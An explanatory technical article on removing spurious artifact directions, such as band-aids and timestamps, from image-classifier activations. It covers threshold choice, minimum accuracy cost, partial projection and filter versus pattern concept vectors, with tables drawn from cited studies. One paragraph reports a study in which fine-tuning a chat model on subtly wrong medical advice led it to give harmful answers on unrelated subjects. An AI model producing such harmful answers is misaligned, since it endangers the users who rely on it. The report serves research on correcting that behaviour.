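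| Overlap | Share of class response deleted | Benign accuracy, z at benign mean | Malignant accuracy, z at benign mean | Accuracy in each class, z midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 99% | 88% | 96% |
| 0.8 | 64% | over 99.9% | 18% | 88% |

At an overlap of 0.8, accuracy averaged over the two classes falls by 39 percentage points if z is at the benign mean and by 9 if z is midway between their means. About three quarters of the 39-point loss therefore comes from a misplaced threshold, which a developer could fix by changing one constant.

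Bareeva and colleagues report a case that fits this pattern. For the green-box artifact in FunnyBirds, the clean pictures that supplied z all came from the first species. Deleting the green-box direction pushed clean pictures of the second species towards or across the decision boundary.

To put z midway between the two clean class means, a developer should average those means rather than all clean images. ISIC has 10,325 benign images without a patch and 2,506 malignant ones, according to Nauta and colleagues, so the average of all of them lies only about a fifth of the way from the benign mean to the malignant one.

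Placing z midway is not always right either, because the shortcut may have displaced the original threshold. Anders and colleagues illustrate this with logistic regression on two-dimensional points, where an artifact occurs only in class A. With z at the clean mean of class A, the corrected boundary is somewhat too close to class A. They suggest using the mean of all class A samples instead, including those with the artifact. This moves z towards the artifact, which adds evidence for class A to every score and pushes the boundary back towards the middle. However, it no longer leaves the scores of clean samples unchanged, which was their original aim. In the running example, the same change would do harm because it would make every lesion score as more benign, when the malignant images are already on the benign side.

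Some methods have no reference point and set the component along v to zero, which is the same as choosing z = 0. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) warns that a classifier may rely on a large, nearly constant component as part of its threshold, even if that component carries no information about the input. For example, we can add 10 to every activation in the original two-number layer, where the head's score is the second activation minus the first, minus 2. The clean means become (11, 11) and (11, 15) and still score −2 and +2. The artifact vector (1, 0) has no overlap with d, but setting the first activation to zero changes these scores to 9 and 13, so the head labels everything malignant.

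*Eliciting Latent Predictions* therefore resets directions to their average over a dataset. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. This is probably because a unit that is inactive for most images and very active for a few has a typical value of zero, and its mean may be a value it rarely takes. This suggests checking the choice of z on clean images from every class.

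### Several artifacts at once

When a developer deletes several artifact vectors together, the matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ replaces vvᵀ and projects onto the subspace those vectors span. The score changes by −w·P(a − z), and the class evidence deleted is w·Pd. If w is parallel to d, the share deleted is ‖Pd‖²/‖d‖². This is the squared cosine of the angle between d and the subspace, as *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) shows for a general subspace.

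If the artifact vectors are perpendicular to one another, their squared cosines with d add up. Projecting out one artifact with an overlap of 0.3 removes 9% of the class response, and projecting out ten removes 90%. If z is at the benign mean, projecting out the sixth would move the average malignant image across the threshold.

If the artifact vectors overlap with each other, adding the squares gives the wrong answer. For two vectors whose cosines with d are c₁ and c₂ and whose cosine with each other is r, the share is

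(c₁² + c₂² − 2rc₁c₂) / (1 − r²)

Projecting out two similar vectors can delete far more class evidence than projecting out either one alone, although two identical vectors delete no more than one. With c₁ = 0.3, c₂ = 0 and r = 0.9, the deleted share is 47%. The vectors are nearly parallel, so their small difference determines the second dimension of the subspace, and in this case that difference points largely along d. Listing each artifact's overlap with the class direction would not reveal this.

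Adding up the squared cosines between each artifact vector and the class direction d can understate how much of d lies in the artifacts' joint subspace. In a three-dimensional toy example by Bareeva and colleagues, clean samples of Class 1 centre on (0, 8, 0) and those of Class 2 on (6, 1, 1). Two artifacts occur in Class 1, and the samples containing them centre on (1, 8, 8) and (1, 1, 8). If each artifact vector is the difference between the centre of its samples and that of the clean Class 1 samples, the cosines with d are 0.19 and 0.64. Their squares add up to 44%, but the joint subspace contains 60% of the squared length of d.

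Deleting the artifact direction leaves a single dimension, along which the class means are 5.8 apart instead of 9.3. The standard deviations are 1 in Class 1 and 1.3 in Class 2, so a well-placed threshold on that line would still classify about 99% of each class correctly. Yet when Bareeva and colleagues applied P-ClArC, a significant number of Class 2 samples crossed the boundary of their trained network, because the projection moved the samples while the head stayed fixed.

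There is good evidence that the formula for the change in scores holds in trained networks with a linear last layer. *SCOPE* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies projections that make a network forget whole classes, such as particular people in a face-recognition set, and defines the damage as the average squared change in the scores of the classes the network should keep. For one deleted direction with z = 0, our formula gives this as the average of (w·v)²(v·a)², summed over the weight vectors of those classes. If the activations have the same mean square in every direction, only the sum of (w·v)² varies between deleted directions, and a developer can calculate it from the head without data.

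They compared this geometric prediction with the measured change in class scores on five collections of objects, faces and voices, using ResNet-18 and the transformer Swin-T. R² was between 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 means perfect prediction. Deleting random subspaces with the same number of dimensions changed the scores far less, so the effect came from overlap with the head rather than the number of dimensions deleted. But this measure counts every change in a score as damage, including changes that reduce noise or move all class scores together. For accuracy, Cai and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.92 between the predicted change in scores and the drop in accuracy in the setting where overlap was strongest.

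### Non-linear heads

In a ResNet18, only an average over image positions and one linear layer follow the last block of convolutions, so the head after a correction at that point is linear. In VGG16, the head is non-linear even after the last convolution because more non-linear layers follow it. In any network, the head is also non-linear if the correction is made earlier.

The formula for the change in the score survives if a gradient replaces w:

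F(h(a)) − F(a) = −(g·v)(v·(a − z))

Here F is the non-linear head's score and g is the gradient of F, averaged along the straight line from a to h(a). The equation is exact, but g now differs between images and depends on z, which sets the end of the line. As Anders and colleagues note, many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the head behaves like a linear one within each region. If a and h(a) lie in the same region, g is that region's weight vector and all the earlier results apply to the image.

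The gradient at the starting point can be misleading if the projection moves the image into another region. Suppose part of a head subtracts max(0, 2 − a₂) from the benign score, where a₂ is the second activation. For an image with a₂ = 3, this term and its gradient are both zero, but a projection that resets a₂ to 1 lowers the score by 1. A developer who checked only the gradient on clean images would wrongly conclude that the head does not use this direction.

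Averaging over images can also hide damage. If g·v is 0.5 for half the clean images and −0.5 for the rest, its mean is zero, although the projection may change every score. The artifact's shift can also vary between images. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) therefore inserts the artifact into each image, measures how that image's activation changes, and tests the corrected model's sensitivity along each of these directions. Because both g and p vary, the damage-to-suppression ratio is specific to each image or group of images.

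If an artifact shifts activations exactly along v, the projection removes its effect for any head, linear or not. But the damage to clean images depends on how the head classifies their activations after the projection.

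## The smallest possible cost and partial projection

All the losses so far occurred with the head left unchanged. A developer can also refit the head by training it again on the corrected activations. Refitting corrects a misplaced threshold, restores scores that have shrunk, and lets the head use evidence in other directions that it had given little weight. But it can't recover evidence that the projection has removed.

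In the running example, the layer has two activations, the class direction is d = (1, 0) and the band-aid shifts activations along v = (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out v leaves only the direction (0.8, −0.6). If the clean class means were four noise units apart before projection, they are 3.2 apart afterward, and the best possible head classifies 95% of clean images correctly. The best head for the uncorrected activations would reach 98%, and refitting the head after projection cannot recover the three percentage points lost.

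### The least that equal predictions can cost

Tutoring software can predict how students will perform. Some developers remove information about a student's group, such as eligibility for financial support, so that the average prediction is the same for both groups. In *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026) give a formula for the smallest increase in prediction error that this can cause.

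Let y be the quantity to predict and let t be a yes/no attribute, with t = 1 for samples that have it and t = 0 for the rest. Write ŷ for the linear function of the activations that predicts y with the smallest mean squared error, and t̂ for the one that best predicts t. Let ρ be the correlation between ŷ and t̂. Any linear predictor whose average is the same with and without the attribute then has a mean squared error that exceeds that of ŷ by at least

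Var(ŷ) ρ²

The proof takes four steps. To keep it short, suppose that the activations and y all average zero.

1. The error y − ŷ is uncorrelated with every activation, since otherwise adding a small multiple of that activation to ŷ would improve the prediction. So if we change the prediction from ŷ to ŷ + c, where c is any linear function of the activations, the mean squared error rises by exactly the mean of c², which is Var(c).
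2. Let q be the share of samples with the attribute. The gap between a predictor's two group averages equals its covariance with t, divided by q(1 − q). The error t − t̂ is also uncorrelated with every activation, so a linear predictor has the same covariance with t̂ as with t. Its two averages are therefore equal exactly when it is uncorrelated with t̂.
3. For ŷ + c to be uncorrelated with t̂, the covariance of c with t̂ must cancel that of ŷ with t̂. No covariance is larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so Var(c) is at least Cov(ŷ, t̂)² / Var(t̂). By the definition of correlation, this equals Var(ŷ) ρ².
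4. Subtracting from ŷ the multiple of t̂ that makes the covariance zero reaches this bound, so no smaller cost is possible and no larger one is necessary.

The smallest possible cost is 9% of Var(ŷ), the variance of the best predictions, when ρ = 0.3, and 64% when ρ = 0.8. It cannot exceed Var(ŷ), because a model that predicts the overall average for everyone has equal group averages and a cost of Var(ŷ). The argument also holds for non-linear predictors if ŷ is the best predictor of any form and t̂ is the probability of the attribute given the activations.

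Hounzinhin and colleagues also write the cost as q(1 − q)Δ²/R², where Δ is the gap that ŷ predicts between the two groups and R² is the share of the attribute's variance that the activations explain. When the activations barely encode the attribute, R² is small, but Δ shrinks with it, so the cost is not necessarily small or large.

They illustrate this with simulated data in which belonging to a group shifts a six-number state along some direction. If the outcome doesn't depend on that direction, equalising the averages has zero cost. If the direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction that determines the outcome, the cost is between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the size of the shift. If the two directions coincide, the cost is 1.10 out of a possible 1.12 for a moderate shift, and still 1.01 when the shift is so small that the state explains only 1% of the variance in group membership.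 This is because a linear predictor that uses a single direction has to stop using it to close even a tiny gap along it. So a developer can't conclude from a weak artifact signal that removing it will have little effect on accuracy.

### Why ρ is the overlap after whitening

Suppose y is also a yes/no label, such as benign or malignant. The covariance between the activations and a 0/1 label is the difference between the two group means, multiplied by both groups' shares of the data. It is therefore a multiple of d for the class label, and a multiple of v for the attribute if v is the difference between the mean activations with and without the artifact.

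The weights of a best linear predictor are Σ⁻¹ times that covariance, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. So ŷ has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹d, and t̂ has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹v. Two linear scores with weights r and s have covariance rᵀΣs. Substituting the weights of ŷ and t̂ leaves dᵀΣ⁻¹v, and their variances reduce in the same way to dᵀΣ⁻¹d and vᵀΣ⁻¹v. Their correlation is therefore

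ρ = vᵀΣ⁻¹d / √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v × dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

This is the cosine between v and d after whitening. It measures how much predictive value a head must lose even if it can reweight everything that remains.

The developer must compute all of these quantities on the samples used to measure the error, and the choice of samples can change the answer completely. In the running example, the class means are four noise units apart and a band-aid shifts activations by the same distance. Suppose first that half the lesions are benign and that a random half of each class has a band-aid. The ordinary overlap between v and d is 0.6, but ρ is 0.17, so making the averages equal removes 3% of the variance of the best predictions. The band-aids add so much variation along v that the best predictor for this collection already relies little on that direction. This already lowers its accuracy on clean images from 98% to 96%.

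Now suppose that half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones have a band-aid, as in the ISIC photographs. Then ρ is 0.80 and the cost is 64%. Requiring equal averages would be a mistake here, because every lesion with a band-aid in this collection is benign, so even a perfect diagnosis would have a higher benign average for the images with band-aids. For an artifact, the formula is informative only on samples where the artifact occurs equally often in every class.

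### What the formula assumes

Hounzinhin and colleagues state that their algebra applies to any yes/no grouping. However, the attributes in their studies are groups of students, and they checked the formula on student records, so applying it to band-aids or timestamps is an inference.

The formula measures squared error, and a given rise in squared error may change many decisions or none.

It also requires only that two averages be equal. The averages would still match if a band-aid raised the benign score for half the images and lowered it by the same amount for the rest. A developer who wants the classifier to ignore band-aids altogether needs a stricter condition, and may lose more accuracy.

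The assumption that matters most for artifact correction is that the predictor was optimal before the change. If a predictor f is not optimal, changing it by c changes the mean squared error by

mean of c² + 2 × mean of (f − y)c

The second term is zero for the best predictor, but otherwise it can be positive or negative. A classifier that has learned a shortcut is far from optimal on images where the shortcut doesn't work, so removing the artifact can reduce its error there. This is consistent with the running example, where projection raised clean accuracy from 92% to 95%. The gap between the corrected classifier and the best predictor that can use all of the activations is still at least Var(ŷ) ρ².

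### After refitting, only the deleted directions matter

P-ClArC moves each activation perpendicularly onto the surface where the artifact component is constant. It could also move the activation there at a slant. Both maps delete the same direction but leave the activations in different places, so a well-chosen slant might seem to preserve some class evidence.

Any two projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions if the developer refits a linear head without a penalty on large weights (regularization). Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove this in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* for linear and logistic regression, as long as the training loss has a single best solution.

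The proof relies on both projections preserving the same information. If the first projection maps two activations to the same point, they differ only along a deleted direction, so the second projection also maps them to the same point. An invertible linear map therefore turns one set of corrected activations into the other. Any head for the first set has a counterpart for the second that gives the same scores, so training finds the same best predictions in both cases.

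The running example shows this with z at the origin. The perpendicular projection turns an activation (a₁, a₂) into

(a₁ − 0.75a₂) × (0.64, −0.48)

A slanted projection can instead slide the activation along v until its second entry is zero, which gives

(a₁ − 0.75a₂) × (1, 0)

Both outputs contain the single number a₁ − 0.75a₂ and nothing else. A refitted head can rescale this number as it likes, so the two are equally good. For the original head with w = (1, 1), they are very different. It multiplies the number by 0.16 after the perpendicular projection and by 1 after the slanted one, so the slanted projection leaves its class response intact. (The signal-to-noise ratio is 0.80 in both cases, so the difference here is in the size of the scores.)

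Regularization also breaks the equivalence. To get a class response of 1, a head needs a weight vector of length 1.25 after the perpendicular projection but only length 1 after the slanted one. A penalty on large weights therefore favours the slanted projection. Holstege and colleagues' method, SPLICE, chooses a slanted projection that keeps the covariance between activations and the class label unchanged.

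The theorem was also tested on short biographies, by training a language model to recognise professors and deleting the direction for gender. With a very weak penalty, the accuracy differences between projections were indistinguishable from zero. In a version with 28 professions and 81.3% accuracy before any deletion, the perpendicular projection lowered accuracy to 78.4% with the last layer frozen. LEACE, a slanted projection that takes correlations between activations into account, lowered it only to 81.1%. After refitting, the two reached 81.5% and 81.6%. The standard errors of the refitted figures exceed one percentage point, so there could still be a small difference, but refitting recovered almost all of the three-point loss.

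The theorem also implies that P-ClArC followed by a least-squares refit reaches the minimum cost, even though its projection doesn't use whitening. This holds when the deleted direction v is the difference between the mean activations with and without the artifact. A linear head then has the same average output with and without the artifact exactly when it gives v no weight, and these are the same heads that the refit can produce after deleting v.

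An experiment with language models also suggests that a network can adapt to a deleted direction. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) trained a small chat model on subtly wrong medical advice, which also made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They deleted a direction associated with this side effect, either during training or only when the finished model was in use. A second model graded from 0 to 5 how closely the medical answers followed the style of the training data. The average was 2.28 without deletion, 2.85 with deletion during training and 1.18 with deletion only in use. But the model gave fewer harmful answers with deletion only in use (0.3%) than with deletion during training (1.3%), so part of the difference in scores may reflect a stronger correction.

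### Removing only part of the artifact component

If a full projection costs too much, a developer can remove a share λ of the artifact component:

h(a) = a − λ v vᵀ(a − z)

Partial projection changes nothing at λ = 0 and is the usual P-ClArC at λ = 1. For a frozen linear head, it is equivalent to changing the weights from w to w − λ(w·v)v. This removes λ(w·v)(v·p) of the band-aid's effect and λ(w·v)(v·d) of the class response. Both amounts are proportional to λ, so the ratio of class response lost to band-aid effect removed stays at (v·d)/(v·p). Lowering λ therefore restores some of the class response, but it also restores reliance on the band-aid in the same ratio.

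Partial projection makes sense only if the head stays frozen or its weights are constrained. For any λ below 1, the projection shrinks the artifact component but doesn't remove it. A head refitted without regularization on the original training images can therefore increase its weight along v, doubling it at λ = 0.5, for example, and make the same predictions it would have made without the projection.

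The minimum-cost formula also has a partial version. Suppose that a predictor only has to close a share λ of the gap between the two averages. The smallest increase in squared error is then

λ² Var(ŷ) ρ²

The proof is the same, except that c has to cancel only a share λ of the covariance. Closing half of the gap therefore has a quarter of the full cost, and closing 90% has 81% of it.

This is consistent with the frozen head losing class response in proportion to λ, because the two laws describe different quantities. Halving the projection halves the change in every score. Squared error is at its minimum at the best predictor, so the increase in error depends on the square of that change, and halving the projection cuts the increase to a quarter.

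A frozen head that starts at the best predictor also follows the λ² law under P-ClArC, but usually with a larger constant, because the perpendicular projection ignores correlations between activations. Accuracy follows a similar pattern in the example. Consider a head that never learned the shortcut and has the ideal weights for clean images, w = (1, 0). If the class means are four noise units apart and the threshold is midway between them, full projection lowers the head's clean accuracy by 3.2 percentage points and half-strength projection lowers it by 0.5.

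Suppose a head has learned the shortcut, and we apply only a fraction λ of the projection. Its mean squared error on clean images then changes by λ² × mean of c² + 2λ × mean of (f − y)c, where f is the head's output before projection, y is the target, and c is the change in output that a full projection makes. If the second term is negative, the error falls at first as λ increases, then rises as the squared term grows faster. The error can reach its minimum before λ = 1, in which case a partial projection gives a lower error than a full one.

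### The best strength for clean images can leave the shortcut in place

The original head in the running example has weights w = (1, 1), which become (1 − 0.84λ, 1 − 1.12λ) at strength λ. The table gives the class response, the band-aid's effect on the score and the score's standard deviation for d = (1, 0), p = (0.6, 0.8) and noise of 1 in each direction. For the two accuracy columns, d and p are again four times as long, with z and the threshold midway between the clean class means.

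| λ | Class response | Artifact effect | Noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on malignant lesions with a band-aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.41 | 92% | under 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 94% | 1% |
| 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 98% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.20 | 95% | 95% |

Clean accuracy peaks at λ = 0.89, where the second weight is almost exactly zero. The head then uses only the first activation, which is ideal for clean images because the second activation carries only noise there. At full strength, the second weight becomes negative. The negative weight adds noise on clean images, but it cancels the part of the band-aid's shift that lies along the first activation.

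At λ = 0.89, the projection removes 89% of the band-aid's effect, but the classifier still labels two thirds of the malignant lesions with a band-aid as benign. This happens because the projection also removes three quarters of the class response. The remaining band-aid effect is small in absolute terms, but it is more than half of the remaining separation between the classes, which is enough to push the average malignant lesion with a band-aid over the threshold. The percentage of the artifact effect removed is therefore a poor measure, on its own, of how safe the corrected classifier is.

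Half strength does even less for these patients. It removes half of the band-aid's effect and gains them about one percentage point.

### What sweeps of correction strength have found

Published curves of accuracy against λ for P-ClArC in image classifiers are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from methods that vary the strength of a different correction and from comparisons between no projection and full projection.

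*From Hope to Safety* has the most relevant curves. It introduces RR-ClArC, which trains the head further with an added penalty instead of changing the activations. The penalty is the squared dot product of the score's gradient with the artifact vector, so it pushes the head to stop responding to changes along v. The experiments varied the penalty's strength in VGG-16 networks on four datasets: hand X-rays with a brightness artifact, skin lesions with a faint hidden pattern, ImageNet photographs with a timestamp, and celebrity faces in which collars are correlated with non-blond hair.

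On test images with the artifact, accuracy rose with the penalty up to a turning point and then fell. Heatmaps showed the least reliance on the artifact near that point. With stronger penalties, the heatmaps for X-rays and skin lesions stopped making sense. The paper's explanation is that a strong penalty can be expected to do harm if the artifact vector is inaccurate or if the artifact shares directions with useful features. The drop in accuracy is consistent with collateral damage, but the experiment didn't vary the overlap, so it can't separate that cause from the ordinary difficulty of training with a very large penalty.

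The curves also don't carry over directly to λ. A head trained with a penalty can learn to use other evidence as it stops relying on the artifact, but a frozen head can't. λ also has a different scale. The best penalty for the X-rays, measured on validation images, was 10⁸ for VGG-16, 5 × 10⁹ for ResNet-18 and 5 × 10¹¹ for EfficientNet-B0. For ResNet-18, the chosen penalty raised accuracy on images with the artifact from 46.3% to 74.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 75.1% to 71.1%.

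*Toward Robust Medical Fairness* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models that match medical images with text. It varies a coefficient that controls how gently a projection removes sensitive attributes, such as a patient's demographic group, from the text side of the model. An intermediate value gave the fairest predictions. Gentler removal left some of the sensitive information in place, and harsher removal hurt both fairness and accuracy. Results changed little around the best value, which helps when the coefficient must be chosen from limited data. But the projection acts on text, so these results are only indirect evidence about image activations.

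*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy without removal and with full-strength removal for a method modelled on P-ClArC. The method removes concept vectors from the activations of frozen image classifiers, then rescales each activation to its original length. One classifier distinguished waterbirds from landbirds and had been trained on photographs where the background usually indicated the type of bird. Removal raised its overall accuracy from 82.1% to 86.4%, and its accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 45.9% to 63.8%. For a classifier of blond hair that had learned to rely on gender, overall accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.9%, while accuracy in the worst group rose from 43.4% to 53.8%.

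The gain in overall accuracy on birds is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing randomly chosen concepts also raised overall accuracy, to 84.8%. Random removal did not help the worst group, so the worst group's improvement probably does come from suppressing the background. Each curve has only two points, so we can't tell whether a strength between them would have done better.

### Choosing λ on held-out data

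A developer can choose λ by testing a range of values on images not used to train the classifier or estimate v and z. The set should contain clean images of every class and poisoned copies of them, with the artifact inserted into all classes alike. For each λ, the developer records each class's accuracy with and without the artifact.

Both kinds of image are needed. In the running example, choosing λ using only clean images would give λ = 0.89 and leave most melanomas with a band-aid undetected.

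The poisoning has to happen in the image. Adding a multiple of v to the activations instead would favour λ = 1 even if v is a poor estimate of how band-aids change the activations, because only full projection cancels that shift completely.

The threshold needs adjusting at each projection strength before the comparison. If z is at the benign mean in the example, the average clean malignant lesion crosses the original threshold at about λ = 0.6. A sweep with a fixed threshold would then greatly overstate the accuracy cost of every stronger projection.

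The developer also has to decide in advance how to weigh accuracy on images with and without the artifact. They could weight the two by how often the artifact will occur in use. In the example, with equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions, λ = 0.89 has a higher average accuracy than λ = 1 as long as fewer than about 10% of images have a band-aid, but it misses two thirds of the malignant lesions in images with a band-aid. For a medical classifier, it seems better to choose the λ with the highest accuracy on the combination of class and artifact where the classifier does worst, or to set a minimum accuracy for that group and then maximise clean accuracy. If the minimum were 90%, for example, both rules would select λ = 1 from the four strengths in the table.

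Small test sets limit how finely anyone can tune λ. Nauta and colleagues had 361 usable images of malignant lesions with a pasted patch. At an accuracy near 95%, the standard error for a set of that size is about 1.1 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish λ = 0.89 from λ = 1 in the example but too large to distinguish λ = 0.99 from λ = 1.

The final accuracy figures should come from a further set of images that had no influence on the choice. Reusing samples can make the cost look too small. In one simulation by Hounzinhin and colleagues, an early version of their procedure used the same samples to fit the models and to estimate the cost of a correction, and it gave 0.79 when the true cost was 1.01. They now fit on one set of samples, estimate the cost on a second and check it on a third.

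## Estimating the artifact vector with filters or patterns

In most of the examples so far, the developer knew the artifact vector exactly. In practice, the developer has to estimate it from the activations of images with the artifact and images without it. The two common estimators, the filter and the pattern, can give very different vectors for the same images, and P-ClArC then deletes different evidence depending on which one the developer uses.

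Give each image a label t, which is 1 if the artifact is present and 0 if it is absent. A filter-based CAV is the weight vector of a linear classifier that predicts t from the activation a. Most researchers use a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups, but logistic or least-squares regression also works. Least squares has the simplest formula. It chooses weights h and a constant b to minimise

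mean of (t − h·a − b)² + k‖h‖²

where k sets a penalty on large weights. The solution is

h = (Σ + kI)⁻¹ c

Here c lists the covariance of each activation with t, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and I is the identity matrix.

A pattern-based CAV comes from the reverse regression, which predicts the activation from the label. It minimises

mean of ‖a − ht − b‖²

and the solution is

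h = c / Var(t) = m₁ − m₀

where m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations with and without the artifact. The second equality holds because t has only two values. The regression therefore predicts one point for each group, and the best point is the group's mean.

Once the filter and the pattern are scaled to length 1, they differ only because of the factor (Σ + kI)⁻¹. They are identical if the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They also converge as k grows, because kI then outweighs Σ. The filter's direction therefore depends on how strongly the developer penalises large weights, while the pattern involves no such setting.

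### Why a classifier's weights cancel unrelated variation

Neuroscientists ran into this problem before researchers used CAVs. Many trained classifiers on brain recordings and took large weights as a sign that a brain region was involved in a task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that this inference can be badly wrong. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut the wrong tissue.

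Their simplest example has two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). The weights are equally large, even though the second channel contains no brain signal.

The same can happen with a band-aid. Suppose the first activation rises with both the band-aid and the size of the lesion, and the second rises only with size. The band-aid adds (1, 0), which is the pattern, while the filter is (1, −1). Projecting out the pattern removes the band-aid's whole effect, but it also removes the first activation's information about size. Projecting out the filter preserves all the information about size, because size moves activations along (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the filter. But it leaves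 a band-aid shift of (0.5, 0.5), which has half the squared length of the original.

If size is evidence about the class, the pattern's overlap with the class direction is 0.71 and the filter's is 0. Projecting out the filter therefore removes less class information, but it leaves much of the artifact in place.

Haufe and colleagues give a second example in which the uninformative channel gets the larger weight. The two group means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel's mean differs between the groups. Within each group, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). Using the second channel to cancel noise in the first raises the correlation between the score and the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

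They also show that multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix recovers a pattern. In this example, multiplying (1, 2) by the within-group covariance gives (0.42, 0), which correctly points along the first channel.

### Scaled activations and rotated noise

*Navigating Neural Space*, first released in 2022 and since revised, applied this distinction to CAVs and introduced the pattern-based version. It illustrates the filter's errors with simulated activations in two dimensions. The concept adds (1, 0), so this is the correct direction, and both activations have independent noise of equal variance σ².

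In one simulation, the first activation is multiplied by 1,000 for every sample. A logistic regression without a penalty then divides its first weight by 1,000, which leaves its predictions unchanged. If sampling error had given the original filter a small second entry, making it (1, 0.05), the rescaled filter would be (0.001, 0.05), and its cosine with the correct direction would fall from 0.999 to 0.02. If the second activation carried class evidence, projecting out this filter would delete almost all of that evidence and almost none of the artifact.

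A pattern's first entry is instead multiplied by 1,000, as is the artifact's real effect, so the pattern stays aligned with that effect. Rescaling every activation to a similar range before training the classifier reduces the filter's error, but *Navigating Neural Space* notes that researchers often skip this step.

The other simulation adds noise along a direction (sin τ, cos τ), where τ is an angle that the experimenter varies. Consider all weight vectors of the form (1, u). They all separate the two group means by the same amount, because the means differ only in the first activation. They differ in how much noise reaches the score, and the noise is smallest when

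u = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

For τ = 45° and σ² = 0.1, this gives a filter proportional to (1, −0.83). Its cosine with the correct direction is 0.77, and its score has a variance of 0.18, compared with 0.60 for the correct direction. As the independent noise shrinks towards zero, the filter becomes perpendicular to the added noise. If that noise points almost along the artifact direction, the filter becomes almost perpendicular to the artifact.

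The pattern stays at (1, 0) for every τ, apart from sampling error, because noise unrelated to the label has the same average in both groups.

A tilted filter can also make a classifier appear to use a shortcut when it doesn't. In another simulation, *Navigating Neural Space* used a head with weights (1, −1) and an artifact along (1, 1), so the head did not respond to the artifact. The response measured with the pattern was correctly zero, but the response measured with the filter varied with the angle of the noise. A developer relying on the filter could therefore try to correct a classifier that had no shortcut, and lose accuracy without any benefit.

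### How well the estimates match the artifact's real effect

*Navigating Neural Space* compared filters with patterns by measuring each vector's average cosine with the change in activation that the concept causes. The concepts were timestamps on skin photographs, extra brightness in hand X-rays and the parts that define bird species in FunnyBirds. Patterns scored higher than SVM filters at every convolutional layer of VGG16, but filters were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Rescaling the activations raised the filters' scores, but patterns still scored higher.

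Bareeva and colleagues applied the same measure to both estimators, with matched images ("paired" in the table) and with ordinary images sorted by label ("dataset").

| Network and artifact | Pattern, paired | Pattern, dataset | Filter, paired | Filter, dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, green box | 0.824 | 0.563 | 0.101 | 0.042 |
| ResNet18, reflection | 0.617 | 0.469 | 0.343 | 0.328 |
| ResNet18, band-aid | 0.406 | 0.166 | 0.215 | 0.156 |
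| ResNet18, skin marker | 0.406 | 0.193 | 0.166 | 0.089 |
| VGG16, green box | 0.779 | 0.345 | 0.132 | 0.119 |
| VGG16, reflection | 0.919 | 0.885 | 0.180 | 0.430 |
| VGG16, band-aid | 0.588 | 0.482 | 0.132 | 0.235 |
| VGG16, skin marker | 0.608 | 0.443 | 0.128 | 0.121 |
| EfficientNet-B0, green box | 0.859 | 0.854 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| EfficientNet-B0, reflection | 0.655 | 0.332 | 0.093 | 0.424 |
| EfficientNet-B0, band-aid | 0.454 | −0.077 | 0.054 | 0.080 |
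| EfficientNet-B0, skin marker | 0.440 | −0.012 | 0.088 | 0.056 |

The green box comes from FunnyBirds and the other artifacts from ISIC2019. The pattern scores higher than the filter in all twelve rows with paired images and in nine with dataset samples. The three exceptions are the ISIC artifacts in EfficientNet-B0, where the patterns for band-aids and skin markers show almost no similarity to the artifact's effect.

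Pairing images always improves the pattern, but it lowers the filter's score in four rows. This makes sense if most of the filter's error comes from cancelling unrelated variation, since pairing doesn't remove that variation from either group.

A filter can detect an artifact accurately even if it aligns poorly with the artifact's effect, so high detection accuracy does not show that a vector is safe to project out. Bareeva and colleagues also trained SVMs on dataset samples to flag images that needed correction. In ResNet18, the detector for skin markers classified all held-out images correctly, but a filter trained in nearly the same way had a cosine of only 0.089 with the artifact's effect.

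### What the two estimators do to accuracy

*Navigating Neural Space* also compared the estimators by correcting networks with RR-ClArC, which trains the network further while penalising its response along v. For a linear head, a strong enough penalty has much the same effect as projecting out v and refitting the head, because in both cases the head can no longer use v.

The table gives clean accuracy followed by poisoned accuracy. The filters come from an SVM and from lasso, logistic and ridge regression, and their columns show the range across all four. Timestamps were inserted into 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, and brightness was increased in 20% of the X-rays from one age group.

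| Network and artifact | Uncorrected | Filters | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, timestamp | 82% / 28% | 81–82% / 30–37% | 80% / 69% |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 84% / 54% | 82–84% / 54–60% | 76% / 73% |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 87% / 55% | 86–87% / 54–55% | 86% / 61% |
| VGG16, brightness | 78% / 50% | 69–77% / 55–70% | 78% / 75% |
| ResNet18, brightness | 76% / 48% | 73–77% / 67–74% | 75% / 67% |
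| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 79% / 46% | 79% / 47–50% | 74% / 61% |

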